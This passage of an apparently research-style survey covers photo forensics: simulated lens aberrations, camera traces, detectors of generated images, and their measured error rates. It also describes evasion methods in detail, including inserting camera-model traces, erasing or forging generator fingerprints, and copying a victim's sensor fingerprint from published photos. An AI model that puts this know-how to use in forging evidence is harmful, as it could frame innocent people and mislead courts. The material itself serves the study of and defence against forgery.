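A programmer can apply the formulas for fringes, distortion, vignetting and blur to a finished picture. To test their program, Johnson and Farid made 2,000 pictures of coloured discs and enlarged the blue channel to imitate fringes. Their program's average error was 3.4 degrees, about a sixth of its error on real photographs. They attribute much of the difference to other aberrations in real lenses that their model omits, though discs are also simpler than natural scenes. A fringe made by formula may therefore fit the model suspiciously well, much as the restored demosaicing pattern was stronger than a genuine one.

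Simulating the lens itself avoids this problem. Craig Kolb, Don Mitchell and Pat Hanrahan published the standard method in 1995, and pbrt includes it. The program needs the lens prescription, a table that lists the curvature, width and spacing of each glass surface and the refractive index of the glass. It traces each ray from a point on the sensor to the nearest surface, bends it by Snell's law, and repeats this for each remaining surface. If the ray misses the glass or hits the rim of the aperture, the program discards it. The program follows the remaining rays into the scene and averages the light arriving along them.

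This procedure uses none of the formulas above. Blur arises because rays from one sensor point spread out over anything that is not in focus, and the corners darken because fewer rays get through. If the refractive index varies with wavelength, coloured fringes also appear, and the glass determines the proportions of lateral and longitudinal aberration. ISET3d, free software that works with pbrt, sets up such scenes and lenses, and its companion ISETCam converts the resulting light into sensor values.

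Manufacturers rarely publish lens prescriptions, but they sometimes supply a sealed model for the lens-design program Zemax. The program can then compute where a ray leaves the lens without revealing the glass inside. In *Ray-transfer functions for camera simulation of 3D scenes with hidden lens design* (2022), Goossens, Lyu and colleagues sent many rays through such models and fitted polynomials to the results. The polynomials, called a ray-transfer function, convert a ray's position and direction on one side of the lens into its position and direction on the other. A separate function determines which rays the lens blocks. For six lenses of very different types, the simulated blur of an edge and fall-off in brightness closely matched Zemax's own calculations, except that the picture from a 200-degree wide-angle lens came out too large at its rim.

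The method of Goossens and colleagues assumes that the lens is symmetrical about its axis, and it leaves out diffraction, the spreading of light waves at a small opening. It handles colour by fitting separate polynomials for each wavelength. They left validating that step to later work, so they had not yet checked the effect that Johnson and Farid's test measures.

These comparisons set one simulation against another. Lyu, Kripakaran and colleagues (2021) at Stanford compared a simulation with a real phone in *Validation of image systems simulation technology using a Cornell Box*. They built the same scene from wood and paper and as a computer model. The scene was a Cornell box, a small room with one red and one green wall, which computer graphics researchers have used for decades because light bounces visibly between its walls. They measured the colours of the lamp and the surfaces, photographed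 the box with a Google Pixel 4a and simulated the same photograph. Average brightness and noise in corresponding regions agreed to within a few percent, about as closely as two cameras of the same model agree with each other. They did not know the lens design, so they used an idealised lens and adjusted its blur and fall-off to match the phone.

Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, repeated the comparison with a ray-transfer function from a black-box model of the phone's actual lens. They placed test edges 30 and 50 centimetres from the camera and focused on each in turn. The simulated blur matched the phone's to within a few percent, both in and out of focus. They also measured noise in 500 evenly lit patches, and it grew with brightness in nearly the same way in the simulated and real pictures.

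The simulation matched the phone's fall-off in brightness less well. The lens model predicted that a point 3 millimetres from the centre of the sensor would be about 60% dimmer than the centre, but in the real phone it was about 70% dimmer, so the simulated picture was about a third too bright there. This was probably because the simulation had no model of the microlenses, the tiny lenses on top of the pixels. Lyu and colleagues used the measured fall-off instead. They also corrected the simulated colours with measurements of a colour chart under three kinds of light. Some of the agreement therefore came from calibrating the simulation against the phone, which a forger who owns the same model of phone can also do.

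Lyu and colleagues did not test three things that matter for forensics. Their test edges lay only 0.7 and 0.8 millimetres from the centre of a sensor whose corners are 3.5 millimetres away, and most aberrations grow towards the corners. They did not compare coloured fringes, and they compared nearly raw sensor values because the phone's processing is proprietary. An examiner usually receives a processed JPEG, so a forger still has to imitate that processing after simulating the light.

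The effort is modest for someone with a strong motive. One picture at the phone's full resolution took 15 hours on a computer with 40 processor cores, and Lyu and colleagues expected it to take about an hour and a half on a newer graphics card. Modelling the scene is harder. Their box held a few plain objects, and a convincing street or face takes far more work, though the renderer then computes its shadows correctly and automatically.

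Faster simulators leave more out. Chen and colleagues considered an hour per picture too slow for training robots, so DiffPhysCam takes the image of an ideal pinhole camera and adds distortion, vignetting, defocus, exposure and noise as separate processing steps. It treats the lens as a single thin piece of glass and ignores both the wave nature of light and the way refraction varies with colour. As a result, it omits diffraction and chromatic aberration as well as the following effects:

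- Coma, which smears a point of light near the edge of the frame into a small comet shape.
- Astigmatism, which makes lines that point at the centre and lines that circle it come into focus at different distances.
- Field curvature, which makes the corners soft when the centre is sharp.
- Lens flare and veiling glare, the bright patches and haze that arise when light reflects back and forth between lens elements.

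A picture from DiffPhysCam would probably pass a check of its distortion, vignetting or blur, because the simulator uses the same formulas as the examiner. A night scene might reveal more, because most wide lenses should show some coma on street lamps near the corner of the frame, while a simulator of this kind renders each lamp as a round spot. But good lenses suppress coma and flare, so round spots alone are only weak evidence that a picture is simulated.

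### Generative models with camera settings

Generative models learn lens effects from their training photographs, so researchers have mostly asked whether the output follows a requested camera setting. Several systems add camera controls to an existing generator. PreciseCam guides an image generator with numerical camera parameters. According to *DeltaCam* (2026), AKiRa does something similar for video and adds aperture and lens distortion to the pinhole camera model. Bokeh Diffusion lets users set the amount of background blur with a number, but Shrivastava and colleagues point out that it was trained on synthetic blur.

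Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether generated blur follows the requested aperture. They had image generators produce the same scene at a series of f-numbers and counted how often a smaller f-number (a wider aperture) gave a blurrier picture. With SDXL, a widely used image generator, this happened 48% of the time when the aperture was given in the text prompt, no better than chance. Camera Settings as Tokens, a system trained on photographs together with their camera settings, reached 56%.

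Their own system scored 94 to 97%, depending on the blur program. It generates a picture in which everything is sharp, estimates the distance of each part with a second network, and chooses a focus distance with a third. Then it applies the formula above for the disc diameter. The large gain came from adding a simulated thin lens to the generator. But the score covers only the order of the pictures, so a system could get every order right and still apply the wrong amount of blur.

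Video generators had similar trouble in *Every Camera Effect, Every Time, All at Once* (Liu, Xie et al., 2025). Its current version, from late 2026, covers Sora 2 Pro, Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 2.2. One prompt asked for a skateboarder through a fisheye lens with a 180-degree view, but the results did not show that field of view. Another asked for chess pieces through a 35 mm lens at f/16, which should leave most of the board sharp, but the background stayed blurry.

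A third prompt asked for a fast electric fan photographed with a rolling shutter and a readout time of 40 milliseconds. Most phone sensors read their rows one after another, so an object that moves during the readout looks skewed. At this readout time, an object that crosses the frame at 1,000 pixels per second is displaced by 40 pixels between the top and bottom rows. The generated fans lacked the expected skew.

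Researchers have reduced these failures by training on simulated lenses. Liu, Xie and colleagues made three-dimensional reconstructions of 287 scenes from a collection of videos that show each scene from ten viewpoints at once. They re-rendered the scenes through simulated cameras and trained an older video generator on the resulting 4,018 clips. After training, the squared error between the first frame of each generated video and the correct frame fell to about a sixteenth of its earlier value for depth of field and to about half for fisheye views.

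Other systems feed the camera's geometry to the generator directly. *Unified Camera Positional Encoding for Controlled Video Generation* (2025) describes one that produced the requested fisheye view even when the text asked for a telephoto shot. It also handled the standard distortion formula with k₁ = −0.2 and k₂ = −0.05, the values in the example above. But it could not control focus or depth of field.

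Work from 2026 added more controls. *CameraAnything* (2026) reports that leading systems for re-filming a video could move the camera but not change its focal length, and presents a system that does both. *CameraEditor* (2026) has a benchmark of 462 image-editing tasks with exact numerical settings, including a distortion coefficient that ranges from an ordinary lens to an extreme fisheye. *DeltaCam* provides sliders for each frame of a video, and notes that training on precisely calibrated settings ties a model to particular combinations of lens and sensor.

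These tests measure how well people can control a generator, not how well an examiner can detect its output. A forger who wants a picture of a politician at a dinner table rarely cares whether the background blur corresponds to f/2 or f/2.8. If the forger asks for f/16 and the generator produces f/2 blur, the picture still looks like a possible photograph. The blur becomes suspicious only if the forger writes f/16 into the metadata or claims that the picture came from a phone whose small lens cannot blur a background that much. In the phone case, the examiner still has to rule out that the phone's software added the blur.

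### Lens traces in a careful fake

Ordinary lens traces are now weak evidence that a camera took a picture, because they are easy to simulate. One line of code can imitate lateral chromatic aberration by enlarging a colour channel by 0.1%, and public formulas can reproduce distortion and dark corners. Simulation weakens these traces as evidence more than any others shared by a class of cameras. Lens traces are more useful for detecting a pasted object, because the forger has to correct each trace separately, but the published error rates are too high for a single flagged region to prove much.

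Defocus is still useful evidence when the forger added it to a finished picture. A wide lens captures some of the background behind the edge of a nearby object, because the object blocks that light from only part of the glass. Pixels near the edge therefore mix the foreground with bits of background that a pinhole camera in the same place would not capture. A program that blurs a sharp picture has no record of those hidden parts. Goossens and colleagues note that simulators that blur with measured spots of light also fail to account for one object blocking another. Better blur programs split the picture into layers and fill in the missing background. Shrivastava and colleagues found that one of these was slower than the simple formula but gave better results. An examiner can check hair, fingers or a fence in front of a distant background, where the filled-in pixels are most likely to be wrong.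 A fake rendered by tracing rays through a lens passes this check, because the renderer has data for the whole scene. Some genuine phone pictures fail it, because the phone blurred the background in software.

When the claimed camera is available, the corners of the frame are the best place to look for lens evidence. An examiner can photograph a small light at many positions across the frame, record the shape and colour of each spot, and compare the spots with lamps or reflections in the disputed picture. Coma, astigmatism and coloured fringes contribute to the spots' shape, and the off-centre aberrations that Johnson and Farid allowed for may even differ between two copies of the same lens. A forger without the camera would have to guess these details, but its owner could measure them the same way and build them into the fake. Lyu and colleagues measured blur only about a quarter of the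 way to the corners, so it remains open how closely even a well-calibrated simulation would match a real phone in the corners.

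## Noise, colour and processing traces shared by many cameras

The sensor and image pipeline add random noise, a repeating pattern from demosaicing, correlations between the colour channels, and compression artifacts. Some of these class traces are harder to imitate than the coloured fringes and dark corners that a lens produces.

### Noise that grows with brightness

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive N of them receives a number that varies by about √N. For a dark pixel with 100 photons, that is 10 photons, or 10%. For a bright pixel with 10,000, it is 100 photons, or 1%. Reading out the pixel adds noise that doesn't depend on the light. The variance of the noise in a raw file is therefore

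σ² = gm + r

where m is the recorded brightness, r is the variance of the readout noise, and g is the gain, the number of grey levels that the camera records per electron. Raising the ISO setting raises g.

To measure how noise changes with brightness, a program collects small patches of sky, wall or skin, where most of the variation is noise, and plots their variance against their brightness. If a forger pastes a person from a photograph shot at ISO 1600 into one shot at ISO 100 on the same camera, the gain is 16 times higher for the person, so at equal brightness their photon noise has about four times the standard deviation of the noise around them.

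Finished files rarely follow the formula, because tone mapping stretches dark values and compresses bright ones. If a camera stored the square root of the light, photon noise would be equally strong at every brightness. Denoising and JPEG compression change the curve again. An examiner therefore has to compare the picture with others from the claimed camera model, or compare its parts with each other. A fake made entirely by simulation can easily pass, since Lyu and colleagues simulated a phone whose noise curve closely matched that of a real one.

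### Reading the demosaicing pattern

Suppose a plain wall has a green value of 100 everywhere, but noise makes one green pixel read 104. With the simplest form of demosaicing, the camera fills in the missing green value at each of the four adjacent pixels as (104 + 100 + 100 + 100)/4 = 101. A test program that predicts every green value from the average of its four neighbours gets these four pixels exactly right, because it repeats the camera's calculation. For the noisy pixel it predicts 101 and is off by 3.

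The errors form a chessboard pattern across the picture. They are zero where the camera filled in the value, and their variance is about 0.64 times that of the original noise where it measured the value. The test compares the average squared error on the two sets of pixels. In a picture without demosaicing, the two averages should be about equal. Real cameras use more elaborate formulas, so Popescu and Farid's program estimated the weights from the picture. Rounding and compression also keep the errors from being exactly zero.

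The pattern can expose a pasted object too. The colour filter repeats every two pixels in each direction, so an object from another photograph fits the new picture's layout only if it has moved an even number of pixels both across and down, which happens by chance one time in four. To check this, an examiner must know which of the four possible positions of the two-by-two block the camera used. Trying all four instead makes an accidental match more likely. Kirchner (2010) proposed a fast way to work out the layout from a finished picture by finding the most probable sensor values behind it.

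A chessboard is the finest pattern a grid of pixels can hold, so shrinking or strong compression soon removes it. Kirchner and Böhme (2009), in *Synthesis of color filter array pattern in digital images*, showed how a forger can restore it while minimising the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. They also derived approximate solutions whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The forger doesn't need to know which detector the examiner will use, because every test for demosaicing looks for the same kind of publicly known pattern. But the restored pattern can be suspiciously strong, as in the experiment on 1,000 photographs described earlier.

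### Colour channels and compression history

Before JPEG compression, a camera usually converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and often stores the colour channels at half the resolution. Fine detail then comes almost entirely from the brightness channel, so it is similar in red, green and blue.

Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, measured this effect. They kept only the finest detail of each colour channel, took the differences between channels and calculated how strongly these differences correlate. In 200 uncompressed photographs, the correlation lay between about 0.1 and 0.45. Converting the colours and halving their resolution raised it by at least 0.2, and JPEG compression at medium quality raised it almost as much. Images from the generators DALL-E 2 and SDXL had correlations of only −0.1 to 0.15,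 but those from Midjourney 5 and Adobe Firefly had about the same correlations as compressed photographs. A very low correlation is therefore a reason to suspect a generator, but a normal one is only weak evidence of authenticity.

JPEG's rounding step also leaves evidence of how many times someone has saved a file. Suppose a camera rounds the strength of one wave pattern to multiples of 3, and an editing program later rounds it to multiples of 2. The strengths 3, 6, 9 and 12 become 4, 6, 10 and 12. No block ends up with a strength of 2, 8 or 14, so a histogram of the strengths has a gap at every third multiple of 2. In practice, the gaps are blurred because the pixel values are also rounded between the two saves.

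Such gaps contradict a claim that the file came straight from the camera. They don't show what happened between the two saves, and a messaging app would leave similar gaps in an authentic photograph. They are more informative when one part of the picture lacks them. An object pasted from elsewhere has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the picture's grid of 8 by 8 blocks, so it usually lacks the compression history of its surroundings.

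JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, compresses pictures with a neural network. Bergmann and colleagues cite experiments in which detectors of generated images classified genuine photographs in this format as fake, and in which retraining the detectors on such photographs helped little.

### Traces that a network learns

A pipeline combines so many steps that nobody can write one formula for all its traces. Noiseprint, which Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva published in 2020, uses a neural network to extract them. Elliethy (2023) describes the training in *Neural noiseprint transfer*. Two identical copies of a network each process a small patch of a photograph. If both patches come from the same camera and the same place in the frame, training adjusts the network to make the two outputs more alike. Otherwise, it makes them less alike. Since the scene usually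 differs even when camera and place match, the network learns to suppress the scene and keep the processing traces.

A picture's noiseprint is a map the same size as the picture. To find a pasted object, a program looks for parts of the map that don't fit the rest. To identify the camera model, an examiner can average the noiseprints of, for example, 100 pictures from each candidate model and pick the model whose average is closest to the noiseprint of the picture in question.

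Elliethy measured how well this finds forged regions on three collections of forgeries, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the program marks exactly the forged pixels. The score was 0.80 on DSO-1, a set with large pasted objects, 0.52 on a set that imitates professional forgeries saved as JPEG files, and 0.35 on a set that includes objects copied within one photograph. Copied objects are probably harder to find because they carry the same camera traces as the rest of the photograph. All three scores use the best threshold, which an examiner wouldn't know for a disputed picture.

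### What generators get wrong

Many image generators work on a compact numerical version of the picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *Chroma Clues*, Uhlenbrock, Cozzolino and Riess (2026) suggest that the way developers train decoders explains why the colours come out slightly wrong. Developers often use LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing the internal features of another neural network. When Uhlenbrock and colleagues added noise of equal strength to the brightness or the colour of a photograph, LPIPS was roughly four times as sensitive to the noise in brightness. Training therefore does little to correct a decoder that gets the relations between colours slightly wrong.

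Their detector measures those relations by sorting the three colour values of each pixel by size and computing quantities such as (middle − lowest)/(highest − lowest), which is 0.5 for a pixel with the values 200, 150 and 100. Doubling the brightness doesn't change this ratio. Four small classifiers then process these quantities at different scales and vote. The detector needed only 400 images from Stable Diffusion and 400 photographs for training, plus another 400 images for tuning.

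The detector averaged 93.3% accuracy across seven generators, with a low of 87.1% for DALL-E 3. Its average fell to 80.3% on Synthbuster, a public test set that other researchers had made with different prompts. Its accuracy on Adobe Firefly images fell from 94.5% to 53.4%. If the detector is equally accurate on real and generated images, a verdict of "generated" is 17 times as likely for a Firefly image as for a real photograph in the first set, but only 1.15 times as likely in the second. An error rate measured on one set of a generator's images can therefore be badly wrong for other images from the same generator.

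In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) calculated how the colour channels vary together within each window of 7 by 7 pixels, then gave the resulting maps and the picture to a standard image classifier. They tested the classifier on 18 generators and measured how often it rated a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, so guessing would score 50%. Adding the maps raised the average score from 83.2% to 85.6%. The gain was much larger for some older generators, such as StyleGAN3, where the score rose from 58.0% to 86.5%.

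The classifier scored only 20.2% on DALL-E 3, even though its training set included 1,000 DALL-E 3 images, and 3.8% on Firefly. It separated Firefly images from photographs almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. Sotelo and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the photographs in the training and test sets. File format may also contribute, since DALL-E 3 delivers its images as JPEG files, as Uhlenbrock and colleagues point out, and compression changes the correlations between colours.

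Different detectors also fail on different generators. In the comparison by Uhlenbrock and colleagues, an older detector by Riccardo Corvi and colleagues was right 97.8% of the time for DALL-E 3 but only 48.4% for DALL-E 2, where the colour detector did much better. Using several detectors therefore helps, although each one adds false alarms. The best-known generators in both studies, including DALL-E 3, SDXL and Midjourney 6, date from 2023, so the results are a weak guide to the generators of late 2026.

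### Giving a fake the traces of a camera model

In *SpoC* (2021), Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues trained a network to give generated pictures the traces of a chosen camera model. They assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the examiner's detector and has only sample photographs from the target camera model, 400 in their experiments. To learn which details distinguish camera models, they trained a second network on about 20,000 public photographs from 600 models.

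They then tested the altered pictures on four classifiers that choose among ten camera models and are right for 74% to 97% of genuine patches. The classifiers assigned 56% to 73% of the altered pictures to the target model, compared with 10% expected by chance. The researchers also tried a standard attack that calculates tiny pixel changes against one known classifier, Xception. It succeeded 98% of the time against Xception, but between 0.2% and 25% of the time against the other three. An attack tuned to one detector may therefore be useless against another, while copying the camera's traces works less often but against all four.

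Five detectors of generated images caught 76% to 99.9% of the original pictures but only 4% to 46% after the same alteration. The best detector raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of real photographs. Before the alteration, a real photograph was over 700 times as likely as a generated picture to pass this detector without an alarm, but afterwards it was only about 1.8 times as likely. An alarm was still strong evidence of a fake. The generators were of an older type than today's, and SpoC copies the traces of a camera model, not those of an individual device.

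Elliethy's attack requires more knowledge because it uses the Noiseprint network itself. It changes a forged picture until its noiseprint resembles an authentic picture's, while barely changing the visible content. On DSO-1, the score for finding the forged region fell from 0.80 to 0.28. The score also fell sharply for a method that combines noiseprints with compression traces, and the attack made camera-model identification much less accurate.

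An ordinary median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, lowered the score to 0.32, almost as far as copying authentic traces did. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from disturbing the fine detail, and the copied traces seem to add little. Examiners can detect the marks a median filter leaves. Elliethy argues, based on the transfer method's design, that the method leaves no comparable marks.

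### Erasing and forging a generator's fingerprint

Generators leave class traces too. If a program filters out the visible content of several hundred pictures from one generator and averages what is left, a faint repeating pattern often appears, which researchers call the generator's fingerprint. An investigator could use it to show that a fake came from a particular generator. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) tested 14 fingerprinting methods against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Each method had to decide which of 12 generators had made a picture of a face. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 2.5% of its range, or about six levels out of 255.

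The attacker either erased the fingerprint, so that the method attributed the picture to any wrong generator, or forged one, so that the method attributed it to a generator the attacker chose. An attacker who did not know the method could collect pictures from all 12 generators and train a substitute classifier. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the most accurate method, a neural network, and against a method based on noise residuals. Without an attack, the two methods were right 98.5% and 66.7% of the time, respectively. The first row gives the results of Cozzolino and colleagues for comparison, with the standard attack for the known detector and SpoC for the unknown one.

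| Goal | Method under attack | Attacker knows it | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as a chosen camera model | Xception classifier | 98% | 73% |
| Erase the generator's fingerprint | Neural network | 100% | 78% |
| Forge another generator's fingerprint | Neural network | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Erase the generator's fingerprint | Noise residuals | 100% | 10% |
| Forge another generator's fingerprint | Noise residuals | 98% | 0.5% |

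Keeping the method secret protects it fairly well against forged fingerprints but much less well against erased ones. Across all 14 methods, forgers without access to the method had a success rate of at most 25.5%. But secrecy is hard to maintain in court, and an attacker who knows the method can almost always forge or erase a fingerprint, although several of the less accurate methods resisted forgery even then. No method was both accurate and robust in every situation.

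Some fingerprints can fail without a deliberate attack. Slight resizing caused one method to misidentify the generator of 98.6% of the pictures it had previously classified correctly, but caused no such errors in another method. Passing off a fake as a photograph is a different task from hiding its generator because, as Yao and Juarez note, a picture that can no longer be traced to its generator may still be recognisable as generated.

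### Edits that leave most of the photograph intact

People also use generators to replace part of a genuine photograph, which is known as inpainting. Common tools compress the whole picture and rebuild it with the decoder, so even the parts outside the edit lose some of their fine noise. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) examined whether detectors respond to the new content or only to this loss. They made 30,000 sets of three pictures: the original, the inpainted version, and the inpainted version with the original pixels restored outside the edited region.

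The generated content was the same in both edited versions, but accuracy dropped almost to the level of guessing. The detector by Corvi and colleagues went from 94.2% to 55.4%, and the commercial services Hive and Sightengine went from over 90% to about 55%. The researchers confirmed the cause by passing real photographs through the compressing and rebuilding step without generating anything. Corvi's detector flagged 91% of them as fake, compared with 1% of untouched photographs. This may also be why detectors mistake JPEG AI photographs for generated images, since JPEG AI likewise rebuilds a picture with a neural network.

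Imitating camera noise worked much less well than putting back the original pixels. When the researchers replaced the noise in the inpainted pictures with realistic simulated sensor noise, the accuracy of Corvi's detector fell only to 83.3%. They attribute the difference to the sensor's fixed pattern and the JPEG block marks, which generic noise doesn't reproduce. A forger who starts from a real photograph doesn't face this obstacle, because the photograph's pixels already carry those marks.

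An editor can evade the detector without knowing about it or meaning to deceive it. For example, Photoshop's Generative Fill keeps the original background, and Corvi's detector reached only 58.1% on its output. Retraining helped a little. A detector trained on equal numbers of both kinds of edit reached 68.1% on pictures with restored backgrounds, but 57.8% on edits from an inpainting tool absent from its training data.

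When only part of a photograph has been generated and the rest is original, most of the picture contains genuine camera traces. Finding them doesn't show whether a disputed face or number plate is real. Examining the disputed region by itself is more useful. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave Corvi's detector only the generated region, its accuracy was about 75%, whether or not they had restored the original background. But half of the edits in their collection covered less than 5% of the picture, and B-Free, a detector designed to avoid misleading shortcuts, caught only 51% of edits that small when the background was original.

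## The noise fingerprint of a single sensor

A fake that copies the traces of a camera model looks as if it came from one of perhaps millions of identical phones. To link a picture to one phone, an examiner needs an individual trace, usually the sensor's pattern of photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) note in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* that police forces around the world rely on PRNU, often in investigations of child sexual exploitation, and cite a 2011 federal case in Alabama as an example of its use in court.

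### From a picture to a score

The examiner first runs a denoising program to estimate what the picture would look like without noise, then subtracts this estimate from the picture. The result, called the noise residual, contains the sensor's pattern and random noise. It also contains remnants of the scene, because no denoiser can perfectly tell fine texture from noise. These remnants are largest in textured areas and along edges.

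One residual is too noisy to reveal the pattern, so the examiner combines the residuals of many pictures from the same camera. Random noise and scene remnants differ from picture to picture and tend to cancel, while the pattern stays. PRNU multiplies the light, which makes it stronger in bright pictures, so the standard estimate gives them more weight:

K̂ = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + …) / (I₁² + I₂² + …)

Here I₁ is the brightness of one pixel in the first picture, W₁ is its residual there, and so on. Suppose the pixel reads 0.5% too high. If there were no other noise, its residuals in pictures where its brightness is 200, 100 and 50 would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the formula would give the correct value, 262.5/52,500 = 0.005. With 20 pictures of medium brightness and other noise of about 3 grey levels, the estimate for this pixel would typically be off by 0.005, which is as large as the value being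 estimated.

The method still works because a sensor has millions of pixels. According to Fridrich, as few as 20 ordinary photographs can give a good fingerprint, depending on the camera, as can about half as many pictures of the sky. To keep traces shared by a class of cameras, such as the demosaicing pattern, out of the estimate, examiners subtract the average of each row and column and apply a further filter, which removes most regular patterns.

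To test a disputed picture, the examiner multiplies the fingerprint by the picture's brightness, which gives the pattern that this sensor should have left in this scene, and correlates the result with the picture's noise residual. In case of cropping, the program computes the correlation ρ at every possible offset. If both patterns come from the same sensor, the correlation has a sharp peak at the right offset and stays near zero elsewhere. Peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how far the peak stands out:

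PCE = (ρ at the peak)² / (average of ρ² at the other offsets)

For unrelated noise in a picture with N pixels, the average of ρ² is about 1/N, so the PCE is roughly N times the squared peak correlation. Examiners usually call a PCE above 60 a match. In a 12-megapixel picture, a peak correlation of only about 0.0022 gives a PCE of 60.

If residuals contained only random noise, a given offset would reach 60 by chance about 5 times in a quadrillion, and trying all 12 million offsets would produce a false match about 6 times in 100 million. The actual rate in the earlier million-photograph test was 2.4 in 100,000, about 400 times higher. Most of those false matches therefore probably had a cause other than chance, such as patterns that several cameras share or pictures labeled with the wrong owner's name.

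The search can still match a photograph to its camera after the image has been cropped, shrunk and recompressed. Fridrich tested this on 720 photographs shot with one Canon camera over four years, cropping each by a random amount of up to half its width and height, shrinking it to between 50% and 100% of its size, and recompressing it. The program tried many scales as well as offsets and matched all but two of the 720. None of 915 photographs from more than 100 other cameras matched.

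### What published photographs give away

A forger can get a sensor's fingerprint only from the camera or its pictures, because the pattern comes from small accidents in pixel size and in the silicon that nobody can predict from the design. But many people publish their pictures. Iuliani and colleagues downloaded more than 33,000 original files for their test collection from Flickr, which can offer photographs at full size. Pictures that a service has shrunk contain less of the fingerprint. In *PRNU-Bench*, Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025) estimated the fingerprints of 76 sensors from five ordinary photographs each, then tried to match several thousand other pictures to the right sensor. With a neural network as the denoiser, the right sensor ranked first 59% of the time when they resized the pictures to 1,400 by 1,400 pixels, 41% at 1,024 and 13% at 768.

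A fingerprint estimate also contains traces of the pictures used to make it. In *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González estimated a phone's fingerprint from one ordinary picture and 24 dark ones, and text from the ordinary picture was still visible in the result. That is an extreme case, but a fingerprint made from 25 ordinary Nikon photographs also showed recognisable traces of at least four of them. Police forces could therefore expose victims if they exchange fingerprints instead of sensitive pictures, believing that a fingerprint reveals nothing about its sources. Using twice as many pictures reduces the leaked information by at most half a bit per pixel.

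### Copied fingerprints and the triangle test

In the fingerprint-copy attack, someone estimates the fingerprint of a victim's camera from published photographs and adds it to a picture from another source, so that the victim's camera seems to have taken it. Researchers have known since 2005 that this is possible, and correlation alone cannot distinguish a copied fingerprint from a genuine one. In 2011 Miroslav Goljan, Jessica Fridrich and Mo Chen published a defence, the triangle test, which uses the remnants of the published photographs in the estimate.

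Each residual in the forger's estimate contains both the sensor's pattern and random noise unique to that exposure. When the forger averages the residuals of 20 photographs, about a twentieth of each one's random noise remains in the estimate, and the forger adds it to the fake along with the pattern. The fake then resembles those 20 photographs more closely than a shared sensor can explain.

To detect this, the victim takes new pictures that the forger can't have had and estimates a clean fingerprint from them. Suppose a published photograph and the disputed picture each correlate with this fingerprint at 0.1. If the two share only the sensor pattern, their residuals should correlate with each other at about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, with corrections for scene content and fingerprint quality. These three correlations are the sides of the triangle, and a measured value of 0.02 between the residuals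 suggests that the forger used this photograph.

Fridrich reports a test with two Canon cameras and six forged pictures, under conditions that favoured the forger. When the forger had used 20 photographs to make a forgery, the test identified 95% to 100% of them, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per photograph. It identified 21% to 63% when the forger had used 100 photographs, and 3% to 15% when the forger had used 200.

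Even at these later rates, the victim can find evidence of the forgery by counting the flagged photographs. A check of 1,000 published pictures should produce about one false alarm. If the forger used 200 of them, the test would flag between 6 and 30, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen also developed a version that tests all the candidates together, and it works even when the forger used more than 300.

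The triangle test needs the photographs that the forger used, so it helps people who keep their originals. It can't expose a forger, such as the camera's owner, who used the camera to take pictures that nobody else has.

Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute published a free toolkit with *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) that lets examiners try both the attack and the test on their own software. He ran 100 trials with simulated sensors. In each, he estimated one camera's fingerprint from 10 pictures and added it to a picture from a second camera until the PCE reached exactly 60. This changed the picture by about 0.3 of a grey level on average, which is too little to see.

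His version of the triangle test takes each pair of the 10 source pictures, correlates the disputed picture with each member and the two members with each other, and multiplies the three correlations. It expresses the largest product as z, the number of standard deviations above the typical result for 20 pictures from unrelated cameras. The average z was 51.7 for the forgeries and 0.9 for the innocent pictures. A randomly chosen forgery had a higher z than a randomly chosen innocent picture 99.9% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.999).

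An examiner also has to choose a cut-off score for declaring a match. If the scores of pictures from other cameras were normally distributed, about 0.13% would exceed z = 3, a common cut-off in statistics. In Geradts's trials, 13% did, and one reached 16.1.

| Cut-off | Forgeries flagged | Innocent pictures flagged | A flag favours "forged" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 3 | 100% | 13% | 8 |
| z = 6.9 | 100% | 5% | 20 |
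| z = 10.2 | 99% | 1% | 99 |

If 10 of 1,000 disputed pictures were forged, a cut-off of 3 would flag all 10 and about 129 genuine ones, so 7% of the flagged pictures would be forgeries. With a cut-off of 10.2, about half of the flagged pictures would be forgeries.

Geradts warns that none of these cut-offs apply to real cases. The simulated pictures had smooth scenes and no demosaicing or compression, and he thinks some of the high innocent scores came from similarities between the simulated scenes. The pictures were also only 128 by 128 pixels, and the simulated fingerprint was about five times as strong as the typical one Fridrich describes.

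For a disputed match, a more important limit is that the trials did not measure how often the triangle test would flag a genuine photograph from the accused person's camera. In a real case, that is the alternative to a forgery, and it would share a fingerprint with all the owner's other pictures. Geradts's innocent pictures came from the second camera, so they had no real match with the first, and an examiner would have had no reason to run the test on them. The older version of the test, which uses a clean fingerprint, does correct for the pattern that pictures from one camera share.

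Newer attacks may be harder for the triangle test to detect. Cozzolino and colleagues trained a neural network to insert a camera model's traces without estimating a fingerprint. Geradts also cites a 2025 paper, *Spoofing camera source attribution via PRNU transfer attacks on physical and AI-generated images*, which extends fingerprint transfer to generated pictures. A successful transfer would tie a particular person's phone to a scene that never happened. Geradts considers it an open problem to detect learned transfers with a method that an expert can explain in court.

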